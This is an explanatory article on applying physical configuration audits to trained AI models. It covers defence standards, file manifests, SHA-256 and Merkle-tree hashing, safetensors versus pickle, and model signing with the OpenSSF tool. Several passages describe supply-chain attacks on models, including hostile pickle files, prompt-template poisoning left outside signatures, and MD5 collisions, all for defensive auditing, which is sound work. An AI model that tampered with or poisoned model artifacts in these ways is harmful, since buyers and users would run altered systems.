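# Physical configuration audits of trained models: hashes, signatures and the limits of artifact identity

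## What a physical configuration audit checks, and why a trained model is an unusual item to audit

A physical configuration audit (PCA) formally compares a finished item with the documents that describe it. Auditors check one unit, such as a radio, an aircraft engine or a computer program, against its specifications, drawings and parts lists, and record every difference. When the supplier has resolved the differences, the documents become the item's product baseline, the approved description of exactly what the customer receives. Any later alteration needs a formal change. The audit is part of configuration management, the engineering discipline of keeping a product and its records consistent as both change.

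Customers now also receive trained models, which are artificial intelligence systems whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer sets by processing examples. A model arrives as a set of files, which an auditor can check against a list much as they would check parts against a drawing. But a physical configuration audit also requires an engineer to read the design documents and confirm that they explain the item, and it is unclear what the engineer would read for a trained model.

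### The definition and the guidance in force

The US Department of Defense standard *Configuration Management* (MIL-STD-973, 1992) defines a physical configuration audit (PCA) as the formal examination of an item's "as-built" configuration against its technical documentation, to establish or verify the product baseline. Later guidance repeats this definition. Elsewhere, the standard refers to "design documentation" instead, and for software it uses "as-coded" alongside "as-built".

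MIL-STD-973 no longer applies. The Department of Defense was already phasing it out when it published *Configuration Management Guidance* (1997), the first edition of the handbook MIL-HDBK-61. The second edition, *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), gives the cancellation date as 30 September 2000 and attributes the cancellation to reforms that began in 1994. Under those reforms, the government stopped imposing its own management standards on contractors. Instead, it asked them how they meant to apply their usual practices, judged those practices against industry standards, and based its oversight more on the contractor's process than on inspection of the product. An industry standard, EIA-649, became the statement of basic principles.

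The Department of Defense has since updated the handbook as MIL-HDBK-61B, *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020), and the American National Standards Institute's online store lists an undated MIL-HDBK-61B(1) as the most recent version. Both are guidance only, and a buyer cannot cite either as a requirement. For binding terms, a buyer can use SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020), a set of hardware and software requirements that the buyer tailors and places in the contract. The last of its five parts covers verification and audit.

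Through all this the definition has hardly moved. The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) keeps the 1992 wording almost unchanged, and so does DAU's *Physical Configuration Audit*, a page that the Defense Acquisition University maintains for people who run programmes. The guidebook describes the PCA as a best-practice audit and leaves the programme manager to decide which parts of a system to examine and how deeply. The form of the evidence is changing faster than the definition. Hettema and Alexander (2026), in *Leveraging Modern Systems Engineering Principles to Enhance the Department of War Software*, recommend digital reviews in place of static packages of documents, with a suggested target of at least 80% of reviews. (The "models" in their paper are engineering models of a system's design, which have nothing to do with training.)

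### The functional audit

The PCA is paired with the functional configuration audit (FCA), which checks test evidence that the item performs as its specification requires. According to *Configuration Verification and Audit*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2001 handbook, the FCA addresses whether the design can meet its performance requirements, and the PCA addresses whether the documents that record the design are accurate.

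Suppose a contractor delivers software for a water pump, and the software has to shut a valve whenever the pressure passes 8 bar. The valve shuts on time in every test, so the software passes its functional configuration audit (FCA). But shortly before the tests, an engineer corrected a timing fault in the program and forgot to file the change, so the source code in the project's records still contains the fault. The software therefore fails its physical configuration audit (PCA) even though it works. The mismatch matters because anyone who rebuilds the program from the records will bring the fault back.

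Under MIL-STD-973, a physical configuration audit had to follow the functional configuration audit or run alongside it. The contractor also had to identify every difference between the tested unit and the audited unit, and certify or demonstrate that those differences did not degrade the unit's function. Without that step, there would be no basis for applying the test results to the audited unit.

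### A software audit from start to finish

The fullest public procedure for software is still the one the Department of Defense published in 1992. Before the audit, the contractor assembles a package containing the product specification, the minutes of the functional configuration audit, a list of approved and outstanding changes, a list of any permitted departures from the specification, and a version description document, which identifies the release and its contents. The documents must already incorporate every approved change.

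The audit team first checks that the product specification documents are complete and reads the minutes of the functional configuration audit to see what the contractor did about the problems recorded there. Then it checks the labels, references and data descriptions in the design descriptions, which explain how each part of the program works. It compares the design descriptions with the source code listings for accuracy and completeness. It also checks that the annotated listings follow the approved coding standards and that the manuals are adequate for operating and supporting the software.

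The other checks concern the delivered object. The team examines the delivery media, which in 1992 meant disks and tapes, against the part of the requirements specification that governs them. If the software will be stored on a chip, the team confirms that the documents include instructions for installing it there and verifying the installation. Finally, someone has to demonstrate that the software can be rebuilt from its source with tools the government owns or will receive. The team compares the rebuilt software with the delivery media to ensure that the two are identical. In the pump example, this comparison would expose the missing change, because a program built from the old source code would differ from the one on the disk.

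The team sorts its findings into comments and discrepancies. A comment may deserve attention but does not delay the audit. A discrepancy is a variance between what exists and what is acceptable, and the contractor has to correct it before the audit can succeed. Each discrepancy goes on a list of actions with someone responsible for closing it. The government then approves the audit, approves it on condition that the contractor finishes the open actions, or disapproves it.

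A successful physical configuration audit establishes the product baseline, and the auditor who signs it is making a statement about the records. The sample certificate in MIL-STD-973 includes a warning that the baseline alone does not mean the government has an operational system that meets its acceptance criteria.

Later checklists follow the same outline. The Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate's *Physical Configuration Audit Checklist* (2018) covers the approved changes, the version description document, and the current listings and design descriptions. NASA's *Configuration Audits*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, recommends that auditors have no direct responsibility for the software and that they sample the records instead of reviewing every item.

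Records that were accurate on the day of the audit can become inaccurate later. The Department of Defense lists the usual causes: haste, unauthorised changes, parts taken from one unit to repair another, overwork, and unfinished paperwork. Sometimes a maintenance crew cannot safely modify a unit without first inspecting it against the approved documents again, as in a PCA, to find out what it contains.

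### Two jobs in one procedure

The audit checks that the item matches its documents and that the documents describe the design in terms a reviewer can read. For the first check, auditors confirm that the disk holds the version named in the description, that the rebuilt program matches the delivered one, and that the installed parts carry the numbers on the drawing. For the second, they may compare a design description with a listing, or check that a specification adequately defines the item, to see whether a competent outsider could understand the item from its documents. NASA's PCA includes several tasks of the second kind: removing every "to be determined" from the specifications, verifying that the detailed design agrees with the overall architecture, and reviewing individual modules of code against the design requirements.

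The published procedures do not separate checking that the documents match the item from checking that they explain it, and for pump software there is little reason to. A reviewer who finds the line in the listing that shuts the valve at 8 bar, and the same figure in the design description, has checked both. The two checks can give different results only when an item can match its documents perfectly and still be unreadable.

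### What training produces

Most current AI models are neural networks. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. At each step the computer takes some numbers, multiplies each by another number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces any negative value with zero. For three inputs the step looks like this:

*y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)*

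The inputs *x* come from the data, such as sensor readings or encoded text. The weights *w* are part of the model and determine what it computes.

Engineers choose how many steps there are and how they connect, an arrangement known as the architecture. They do not choose the weights. The weights usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (this measure is the loss, *L*), and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

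*new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this over many examples, often for weeks on thousands of processors. When training stops, the program saves the weights to one or more files. Running the model afterwards with the weights fixed is called inference.

A single block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers, and a large model has hundreds of such blocks. A model of seven billion weights, small by present standards, fills about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nobody chose these numbers individually. An engineer who opened the file would find blocks labeled by their position in the network, each containing a very long list of values such as 0.0137 and −0.0052.

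### What carries over to a weights file

Most of the matching job applies easily to trained models. A contractor who delivers a model can supply a version description document that lists its files, and an auditor can confirm that those files and no others arrived by using a digest, a short value computed from a file's exact bytes. NASA's advice to sample is unnecessary here because a computer can check every byte. The list of approved changes still applies, since further training produces new weights and so plainly changes the item. In one respect a model is easier to audit than hardware. Copies of a file can be identical, unlike pumps from the same production line, which always differ slightly, so an auditor can establish that the delivered weights are exactly the ones that were tested.

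Rebuilding the item from its source is a less suitable check for a model, because it would mean training the model again at roughly the original cost, and repeated runs often produce different weights even with the same code and data. An auditor would mostly have to rely on records of the training.

Confirming a readable design has no obvious counterpart for a trained model. Suppose the contractor replaces the pump program with a trained model that takes in the sensor readings and decides when to shut the valve. The specification still sets the limit at 8 bar, but the reviewer can find no line in the model that contains it. The model's behavior near 8 bar results from a great many weights acting together, and no design description explains what each weight is for.

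An ordinary executable file is also unreadable to most people, and nobody typed it byte by byte. But a compiler produced it by fixed rules from source code that people wrote, and that code is available, so an auditor can rebuild the file from the code and check that the two match. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training program together with its training data, and both deserve an auditor's attention. The training program describes how the computer searched for the weights, but not which weights it found. The data show the cases the model learned from, but several different rules may fit those cases equally well and disagree about cases outside the data, such as a pressure the pump has never reached.

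Some documents about a model are readable. A description of the architecture gives the number and size of the blocks, and an auditor can check the file against it. But two models with the same architecture can behave very differently. Reports of test scores are also readable, and they are evidence for the FCA. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. If they succeed well enough, their explanations might one day serve as the design description.

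Until then, the certificate in MIL-STD-973, on which the audit team states that the specification is complete and adequately defines the item, is an odd fit for a trained model, because the only document that fully meets that description is another copy of the weights.

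## Listing and hashing the files that make up a model

An auditor who holds a trusted copy of a model's weights can confirm that the delivered weights match it. But the system's behavior also depends on settings, lookup tables and code, usually stored in separate files, and an engineer can change that behavior by editing one of those files without touching the weights. The matching half of a physical configuration audit (PCA) therefore starts with a complete list of the model's parts. The supplier hashes each file on the list, which means computing its digest, and writes the digest beside the file's name. Anyone who receives the files can recompute the digests and compare them with this list, called a manifest.

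### What belongs on the list

Take a detector, a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. For each object it finds, it returns a box, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its list would include at least these parts:

| Part | What it does | A change that alters the results |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine what the network computes | Further training, which shifts the scores |
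| Architecture configuration | Gives the number of blocks and how they connect | A different fixed function between steps, which loads without an error |
| Label map | Turns output number 3 into "truck" | Two swapped lines, so that trucks come out as buses |
| Preprocessing constants | Set the image size and rescale the pixel values | Averages from another camera, which shift every input |
| Decision thresholds | Set the score below which the software discards a box | A lower threshold, which lets more boxes through |
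| Inference code | Loads the files, runs the network and merges overlapping boxes | A looser merging rule, which turns two parked trucks into one |
| Numerical libraries | Do the arithmetic on a particular processor | A new version that adds numbers in another order and rounds differently |

The last entry matters because even tiny rounding differences can change which boxes the model outputs. If the threshold is 0.5, a box disappears when its score falls from 0.5001 to 0.4999.

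A language model has a tokenizer where the detector has a label map. The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, so a model with the wrong tokenizer receives the wrong words. Many language models also run with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the software places before the user's text. The prompt is sometimes stored in a database instead of a file. Operators can rewrite it in a minute, and the model may then refuse requests it used to accept.

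Adapters also need entries of their own. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. In the common method known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the software leaves a block of weights *W* alone and adds the product of two thin blocks to it:

*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* might have 16 columns and *A* 16 rows. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as *W*, yet they can change the model's behaviour considerably. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a checker has to verify the base model, the adapter and the link between them. The link matters because an adapter made for one model will often load onto another whose blocks have the same sizes. A manifest should therefore give the digest of each adapter's base model.

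### A changed threshold and an unchanged weights file

Suppose the detector proposes five boxes in one photograph, with scores of 0.91, 0.62, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.12. The configuration file sets the threshold at 0.5, so the software reports two vehicles. An engineer at an airfield wants to miss fewer vehicles and lowers the threshold to 0.3. The software then reports four. Of the two it added, the one at 0.44 is a truck half hidden by a tree, and the one at 0.37 is a shed.

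The difference between the settings adds up over many photographs. Suppose the contractor's tests for the functional configuration audit (FCA) used images containing 100 vehicles. At 0.5, the detector found 80 of them and raised 10 false alarms, so about 89% of its reports were correct. At 0.3, it might find 92 and raise 60 false alarms, which would lower that share to about 61%. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is typical. Some users would prefer the lower setting, but the contractor's test results only describe how the detector performs at 0.5.

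The weights file is identical in both cases, so its digest is too. An auditor who hashed only the weights would apply the test results to a system that behaves quite differently. The engineer changed one character in the configuration file from "5" to "3", which alters two bits in ordinary text encoding. This changes the file's digest, so an auditor who also hashed the configuration file would notice.

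This works only if the threshold is in that file. Programmers also put such values in source code or in the command that starts the program, or let the operator set them with an on-screen slider. A file digest can't establish a slider's setting, so the baseline needs a permitted range instead of a single value. The contractor then needs test evidence across that range, and the system should log the setting in use.

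### Bills of materials that software can read

A manifest can be a plain text file with a name and a digest on each line. Buyers often also want to know who supplied each part, its version and what it depends on. For ordinary software, that information goes into a software bill of materials (SBOM). The U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) defines an SBOM as a formal record of the details and supply chain relationships of software components.

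The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, published by the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that works on software security, and SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software and now have entries for trained models. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in 2023. A model's entry can include digests, like any other component's, and a model card, which is a structured description of the model's task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX added separate profiles for AI systems and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024.

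For the detector, the useful SPDX fields include one for preprocessing and one for the decision threshold at which the supplier computed a performance figure. An auditor could automatically compare that threshold with the one in the delivered configuration file and find the mismatch between 0.5 and 0.3. CycloneDX has no dedicated field for the threshold, but suppliers can add their own named properties. This information is optional in both formats, so a bill of materials can pass format validation without including a threshold.

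A bill of materials is only the supplier's account of the model. If the supplier forgets to list an adapter, every digest in the document can match while the adapter goes unchecked. The auditor should therefore check that each listed file is present and that each file the system loads is on the list.

### What US defence rules require

US law now treats model weights as something to protect, but it does not expressly require contractors to supply a digest of them. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025 and has two provisions on the security of military AI. One of them, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks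 and attacks that exploit the format of a model file, and it must include standards for auditing AI systems. A report to Congress on existing practice was due by 31 August 2026.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) comes closer to a list of contents. It requires a security framework for AI technology the department acquires. The definition of that technology covers source code, "numerical parameters (including model weights)", methods and algorithms, data from development, and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. The department must then change its procurement rules so that contractors follow the framework. The provision doesn't mention a bill of materials or hashing, so those details depend on how the department writes the framework.

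Congress also wanted the framework to extend existing schemes where possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive information. In July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, suspended the certification's second phase and announced a comprehensive review.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, contains the most detailed current rules. It requires all software on the department's networks to have machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build and its security. Each part of the department must maintain a software bill of materials (SBOM) for "covered software" and include third-party components in it. The build process must also generate a verifiable history of the software's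 origin and a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody for the software and its components.

The instruction does not mention weights in these passages, though a programme office that counts them as a software component could reasonably read the rules as requiring a digest for them. Its one rule on recording AI models requires software teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that they use to generate or test software, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. That rule covers a coding assistant that helped to write the detector's inference code, but not the detector itself. For AI in operational use, the Department of War requires performance benchmarks, checks before deployment and continuous monitoring, which are closer to the work of an FCA.

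The Army considered demanding an exhaustive "AI bill of materials" from its suppliers. According to Breaking Defense's *'AI-BOM' bombs*, it decided instead to request only a "baseball card" of key facts about each AI product, while building up its own ability to check for bad code and poisoned data. A baseball card is easier for vendors to produce, but an auditor could not use one to establish which files the vendor delivered.

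In June 2026 a member of Congress proposed something much closer to a full baseline. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would bar the department from buying goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submits a machine-readable bill of materials. The contractor would have to supply an updated one within 48 hours of a request. The bill of materials would list each model's version, supplier, origin, lineage and "integrity reference", which the amendment does not define, though a digest would be the obvious choice. The bill of materials would also cover the configurations in production use, software libraries, safety filters, datasets and hardware. The detector's threshold would probably count as part of its configuration.

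Bynum offered the amendment to the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which was still moving through Congress in mid-October. By then, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). For now, a buyer who wants a digest for every part of a fielded model should put that requirement in the contract.

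### What a cryptographic hash function guarantees

A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output, and the same input always gives the same output. SHA-256, the usual choice for files, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. It pads the file, cuts it into 64-byte blocks and mixes each block in turn into a 256-bit running value. The running value after the last block is the digest.

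Many functions fit that description, including simple checksums that anyone can fool. A *cryptographic* hash function also has to make three tasks infeasible:

- finding any file that produces a given digest (preimage resistance);
- finding a second file with the same digest as a given file (second-preimage resistance);
- finding any two different files that share a digest (collision resistance).

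The hash function property an auditor relies on depends on who might cheat. An intruder who wants to replace the detector's weights on a server has to match a digest already in the manifest, so second-preimage resistance protects the buyer. A dishonest supplier has an easier job because it controls both files. Unless the hash function is collision resistant, the supplier can prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, submit the harmless one for testing and deliver the other.

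Preimage resistance lets a company publish the digest of secret weights without revealing them, but it does not protect a file with few possible contents. Someone who knows everything in a configuration file except a threshold with two decimal places can hash all hundred or so versions and see which one matches the published digest.

SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. Some files must share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests. The chance that a collision occurs by accident among *n* different files is approximately

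*p ≈ n² / (2 × 2²⁵⁶)*

For a billion files, the probability *p* of an accidental collision is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰. A hardware fault that corrupts the comparison is far more likely, so auditors can ignore accidental collisions.

The same *n*² helps an attacker who searches for a collision deliberately, because each new file might match any earlier one. An attacker who tries files at random can expect a collision after about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, instead of 2²⁵⁶. That is still out of reach, since computers making a combined 10²¹ attempts a second would need around ten billion years. Nobody has published a substantially faster way to find collisions in the full SHA-256 function.

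Researchers have found ways to create different files with the same digest under the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. MD5 produces 128 bits, so a random search would find a collision in about 2⁶⁴ attempts, and cryptographers have known much faster methods since 2004. An ordinary computer can now find an MD5 collision in seconds. The Flame spyware, which came to light in 2012, used one to pass as software signed by Microsoft. SHA-1 produces 160 bits and had no publicly known collision until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same digest, after roughly 2⁶³ computations. The US standards agency NIST has told federal users to stop relying on SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

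Neither MD5 nor SHA-1 has a practical second-preimage attack, so an old MD5 value can still reveal a damaged download. But it offers no protection against a supplier who prepared two files with the same MD5 value in advance. CycloneDX and SPDX both have fields for MD5 and SHA-1 values, so an auditor should check which function a supplier used before accepting a match.

### One flipped bit

A digest shows whether two files differ and gives no indication of how much. In a common 16-bit format for weights, known as half precision, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent *e* and ten hold a fraction *f*. The value of a typical positive number is

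*2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)*

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent is 14 and the fraction is zero. Flipping a single bit can have very different effects:

| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.500488 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

If the weight multiplies an input of 0.2, it normally contributes 0.1 to the sum. After the small change it contributes 0.1000976, which will rarely matter. After the large one it contributes about 6,554, enough to swamp everything else in the sum and possibly ruin the output. Either change alters about half of the 256 bits in the SHA-256 digest.

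This sensitivity is useful in a PCA because any mismatch is a discrepancy that the contractor has to explain. But the auditor cannot tell from the two digests whether the cause is a flipped bit, a different model or a harmless edit to a comment in the file. Even two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different digests. To find out what changed, the auditor needs digests of smaller pieces.

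### Hashing by file, by tensor and by tree

The simplest manifest has one digest per file. Every operating system has tools to produce it, and it covers every byte, including the headers. However, a mismatch doesn't show whether a 140-gigabyte file has a single wrong bit or has been replaced entirely.

A finer manifest has one digest per tensor, an array of numbers such as one block of weights. If a contractor retrains only the last few blocks of the detector, the auditor can confirm that the other digests are unchanged and concentrate on the retrained blocks. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built *Sentry*, a system that supports this check. It hashes models directly on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most neural networks, and produces one digest for the model and, optionally, one for each layer. The layer digests take up little space. For ResNet152, an image model with 932 layers,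 they increased the signed record from 558 bytes to about 294 kilobytes.

A Merkle tree goes further still. The software cuts the data into blocks, hashes each one, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until one digest, the root, remains. For four blocks, with *H* as the hash function and ‖ meaning "joined to":

*root = H( H( H(B₁) ‖ H(B₂) ) ‖ H( H(B₃) ‖ H(B₄) ) )*

If *B₃* changes, the computer recomputes only the digest of *B₃*, the digest of its pair and the root. An auditor with two trees can also find the altered block by following the digests that differ down from the roots.

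Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes. At that size, a 140-gigabyte model has about 17.1 million blocks, and its tree has 25 levels above them. Someone who already trusts the root can check any one block with 25 other digests, 800 bytes in all, without the rest of the model.

Hashing in blocks also helps when a model is too big for the processor's memory. Spoczynski and Melara describe a procedure that loads one block, hashes it and frees the memory before loading the next, then builds the tree from the stored digests. When a new version arrives, the software can reuse the digests of unchanged parts. They warn that a stored result is no longer valid if someone modifies the weights after the check, so an auditor examining a delivery should recompute everything.

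The manifest must record how the supplier built the tree, because the same weights can have many valid roots. One of Sentry's methods copies all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory before cutting it into blocks. Another cuts each layer separately, so a block never spans two layers. Unless the layers fill whole blocks, these methods produce different roots for identical weights, and neither root equals the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file. Gan and Ghodsi confirmed, however, that four different GPU models gave identical digests when the method was the same.

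The algorithms they print also hash only the numbers in each tensor, without its name or shape. Twelve numbers give the same digest whether they form a 2 × 6 or a 3 × 4 array. A manifest of tensor digests should therefore list each tensor's name, shape and number format. The format matters because the same 16 bits can stand for a different value in bfloat16, another 16-bit layout that gives more bits to the exponent.

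Sentry also offers lattice hashing, which adds the block digests together instead of arranging them in a tree. This makes it easy to update the total when someone adds or removes an item, which is helpful for datasets. But it also gives an attacker more combinations of altered blocks to try when searching for one with the same total. Sentry's total is 64 bytes long, whereas the standard settings in Folly, the library whose design it follows, use 2,048 bytes or more. For a defence audit, a Merkle tree built with SHA-256 is the safer choice.

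### Why the file format matters

Software saves a model by serializing it, which means turning arrays in memory into a sequence of bytes. A file digest depends on every detail of that step. Software can save the same weights in one file or thirty, in a different order, or with a different date in the header, and each version has different file digests. PyTorch, a widely used neural network toolkit, can write different bytes when an engineer saves the same model under another file name, because it puts the name inside the file. Tensor digests don't change in these cases as long as the numbers and their format stay the same.

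Opening a model file can also be dangerous, depending on its format. PyTorch traditionally saves models with pickle, a general Python format whose files can contain instructions for the computer to carry out. A hostile pickle file can run a program as soon as someone opens it. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict this by default, but some people still use older versions or unsafe settings. The alternative format safetensors has no place for instructions. A safetensors file contains a short text header, which lists the name, number format, shape and position of each tensor, followed by the raw numbers.

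The auditor therefore has to check a pickle file's digest before loading it. Sentry checks the weights once they are in GPU memory, which catches tampering between the disk and the processor, but hostile code in a pickle file may already have run by then. Anyone using Sentry should also use safetensors or hash the file before loading it.

Even safetensors files have a section for free-form notes. Editing it changes the file digest but not the tensor digests. If the manifest lists both kinds of digest, an auditor can recognise this case immediately and treat it as a documentation problem. The file digest still has to match before the audit can close, because some software acts on those notes.

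### How long it takes

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The time to hash it is its size divided by the speed of the slowest step. One processor core with built-in instructions for SHA-256 can hash about 2 gigabytes a second, so it would take about 70 seconds. If the files are on a hard disk that reads 0.2 gigabytes a second, hashing takes almost 12 minutes. Either time would be acceptable for an audit that happens once per delivery.

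Speed matters more if an operator checks the model every time it loads. Gan and Ghodsi timed the hashing of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that took up 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. An ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, 140 gigabytes would take about seven minutes.

The fastest tree method tested was between 11 and 269 times as fast on a GPU. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function that few processors have special instructions for. With SHA-256, which the comparison processor did have instructions for, the speedup on the same GPU ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all the methods and models. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the SHA-256 speedup reached 52 times for GPT2-XL. Copying the layers together before hashing them took an extra 8.6 gigabytes of memory for GPT2-XL, while hashing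 them in place took 54 megabytes.

Part of these speedups comes from the Merkle tree rather than the change of chip. The GPU hashed many blocks at once, while the ordinary processor hashed each model sequentially, although it had 64 cores that could have shared the work with a Merkle tree. The GPU in the main tests had 48 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 140-gigabyte model. Checking a model that large would require several GPUs or the chunk-by-chunk procedure, and moving the data would take longer. At 32 gigabytes a second, the speed Spoczynski and Melara give for a current connection between main memory and a GPU, the transfer alone would take more than four seconds.

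Spoczynski and Melara estimate that verifying a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. These figures are too loose for planning and do not fit their other estimates well. They expect an ordinary processor to need 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take 36 to 72 seconds. They also mention a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte on the GPU, which is possible only if the model is already in the GPU's memory, because the connection they describe would take about 31 milliseconds to deliver each gigabyte.

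Their sample code for loading a model computes a digest and marks the model as verified without comparing the digest to an expected value. It checks signatures only if the user supplies the signers' keys. It then reads the file from disk a second time to load it, so an intruder could swap the file after the check. To be useful in an audit, the loader would have to compare the digest with one from an approved manifest and load the same bytes it had hashed.

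## Signing a model and verifying the signature

Comparing digests only helps if the auditor has the right digest. If the supplier puts the detector's files and their manifest in one folder on a download server, an intruder who can replace the weights file can usually edit the manifest too, so that the two still match when the auditor compares them. The supplier could read the digest out over the telephone or print it in the contract, which works well enough for one delivery to one customer. For many releases and many customers, suppliers use digital signatures, which let a recipient detect an altered manifest even if it came from an untrustworthy server.

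### Public keys, private keys and certificates

A signer generates two related numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signing program combines the private key with a digest of the data to produce the signature. A recipient checks the signature using the data and the public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature for new data that passes this check.

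RSA, one of the oldest methods, is the easiest to follow. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. For a digest *h*, the signature *s* and the check are:

*s = hᵈ mod n*  and  *sᵉ mod n = h*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a digest of 4 gives 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, the signature. The recipient computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4. This matches the digest, so the signature passes. If an intruder changes the file so that its digest becomes 5, the old signature fails. Anyone who splits 33 into 3 × 11 can work out *d*, so real keys use an *n* of at least 2,048 bits, which no publicly known computer can factor. Tools for signing models mostly use a different method, based on elliptic curves, because its keys and signatures are shorter, but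 the two keys play the same roles.

The recipient still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a file containing a public key, its owner's name and the dates the certificate is valid, all signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. One authority can certify another, which creates a chain that ends at a root certificate. A recipient who has installed the root certificate can check every certificate below it.

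### The OpenSSF format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a signature format made for models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free signing tool that April. They noted that public model hubs gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format. The tool works as follows:

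1. It hashes every file in the model's folder, in pieces if the files are large.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a manifest, using a standard layout for claims about software called an in-toto statement. The entries have a fixed order, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, it then wraps the manifest and the signature in a single "envelope" so that nobody has to keep track of two files.
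4. It adds whatever a recipient will need for the check, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a small file called a bundle. The bundle is detached, meaning that it sits beside the model's files and leaves them unchanged.

For the detector, one signature covers the weights, the label map, the inference code and the configuration file that contains the threshold. Separate signatures for each file would be weaker, because someone could pair the weights from one release with the label map from another and every signature would still pass.

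Signing only some of the files leaves a similar gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's text before it reaches a model. Developers often change these templates after signing, so a signature on the weights does not cover them. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs.

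Even a signature on a whole folder can leave some files out. The tool skips Git version-control files by default, and users can tell it to ignore other paths. An auditor should read the exclusion list and confirm that the system loads none of the excluded files.

### Checking the signature and reading a failure

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that recipients start with a written policy on whose signatures they accept. The recipient confirms that the signer is on that list and that the signature fits the manifest. The tool then hashes the files on disk again and compares each digest with the one in the manifest. The model passes only if every component matches. In a physical configuration audit (PCA), any of these failures would be a discrepancy:

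| Finding | What it means |
|---|---|
| The signature does not fit the manifest | Someone altered the manifest or the signature, the bundle is damaged, or the auditor has the wrong public key |
| The signature fits, but the signer is not on the approved list | The signature is genuine but comes from the wrong party, such as an impostor or an employee using a personal account |
| The certificate does not lead to a trusted root, or had expired before the signing | Nobody the auditor trusts has confirmed who held the key at that time |
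| A digest differs | The file changed after signing, through damage, tampering or a well-meant edit |
| A listed file is missing | The download is incomplete, or someone removed the file |
| An unlisted file is present | Someone added a file, perhaps an adapter, that the system may load |

A check can also pass when it should fail. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* have the user download the model, the signature and the certificate from NGC, the company's online catalogue. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three. A careful customer would obtain the certificate once through a separate channel and keep it. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the verification tool itself, which is sensible because a doctored copy could print "Verification succeeded" for any model.

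When every check passes, the auditor knows that someone who held this private key vouched for these bytes. CoSAI similarly adds "as attested by identity A" to each statement about a model. It also cautions that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A dishonest signer's signature is as valid as an honest one's. Liu and Tsai (2026) make this point in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* about companies that publish converted copies of other developers' models.

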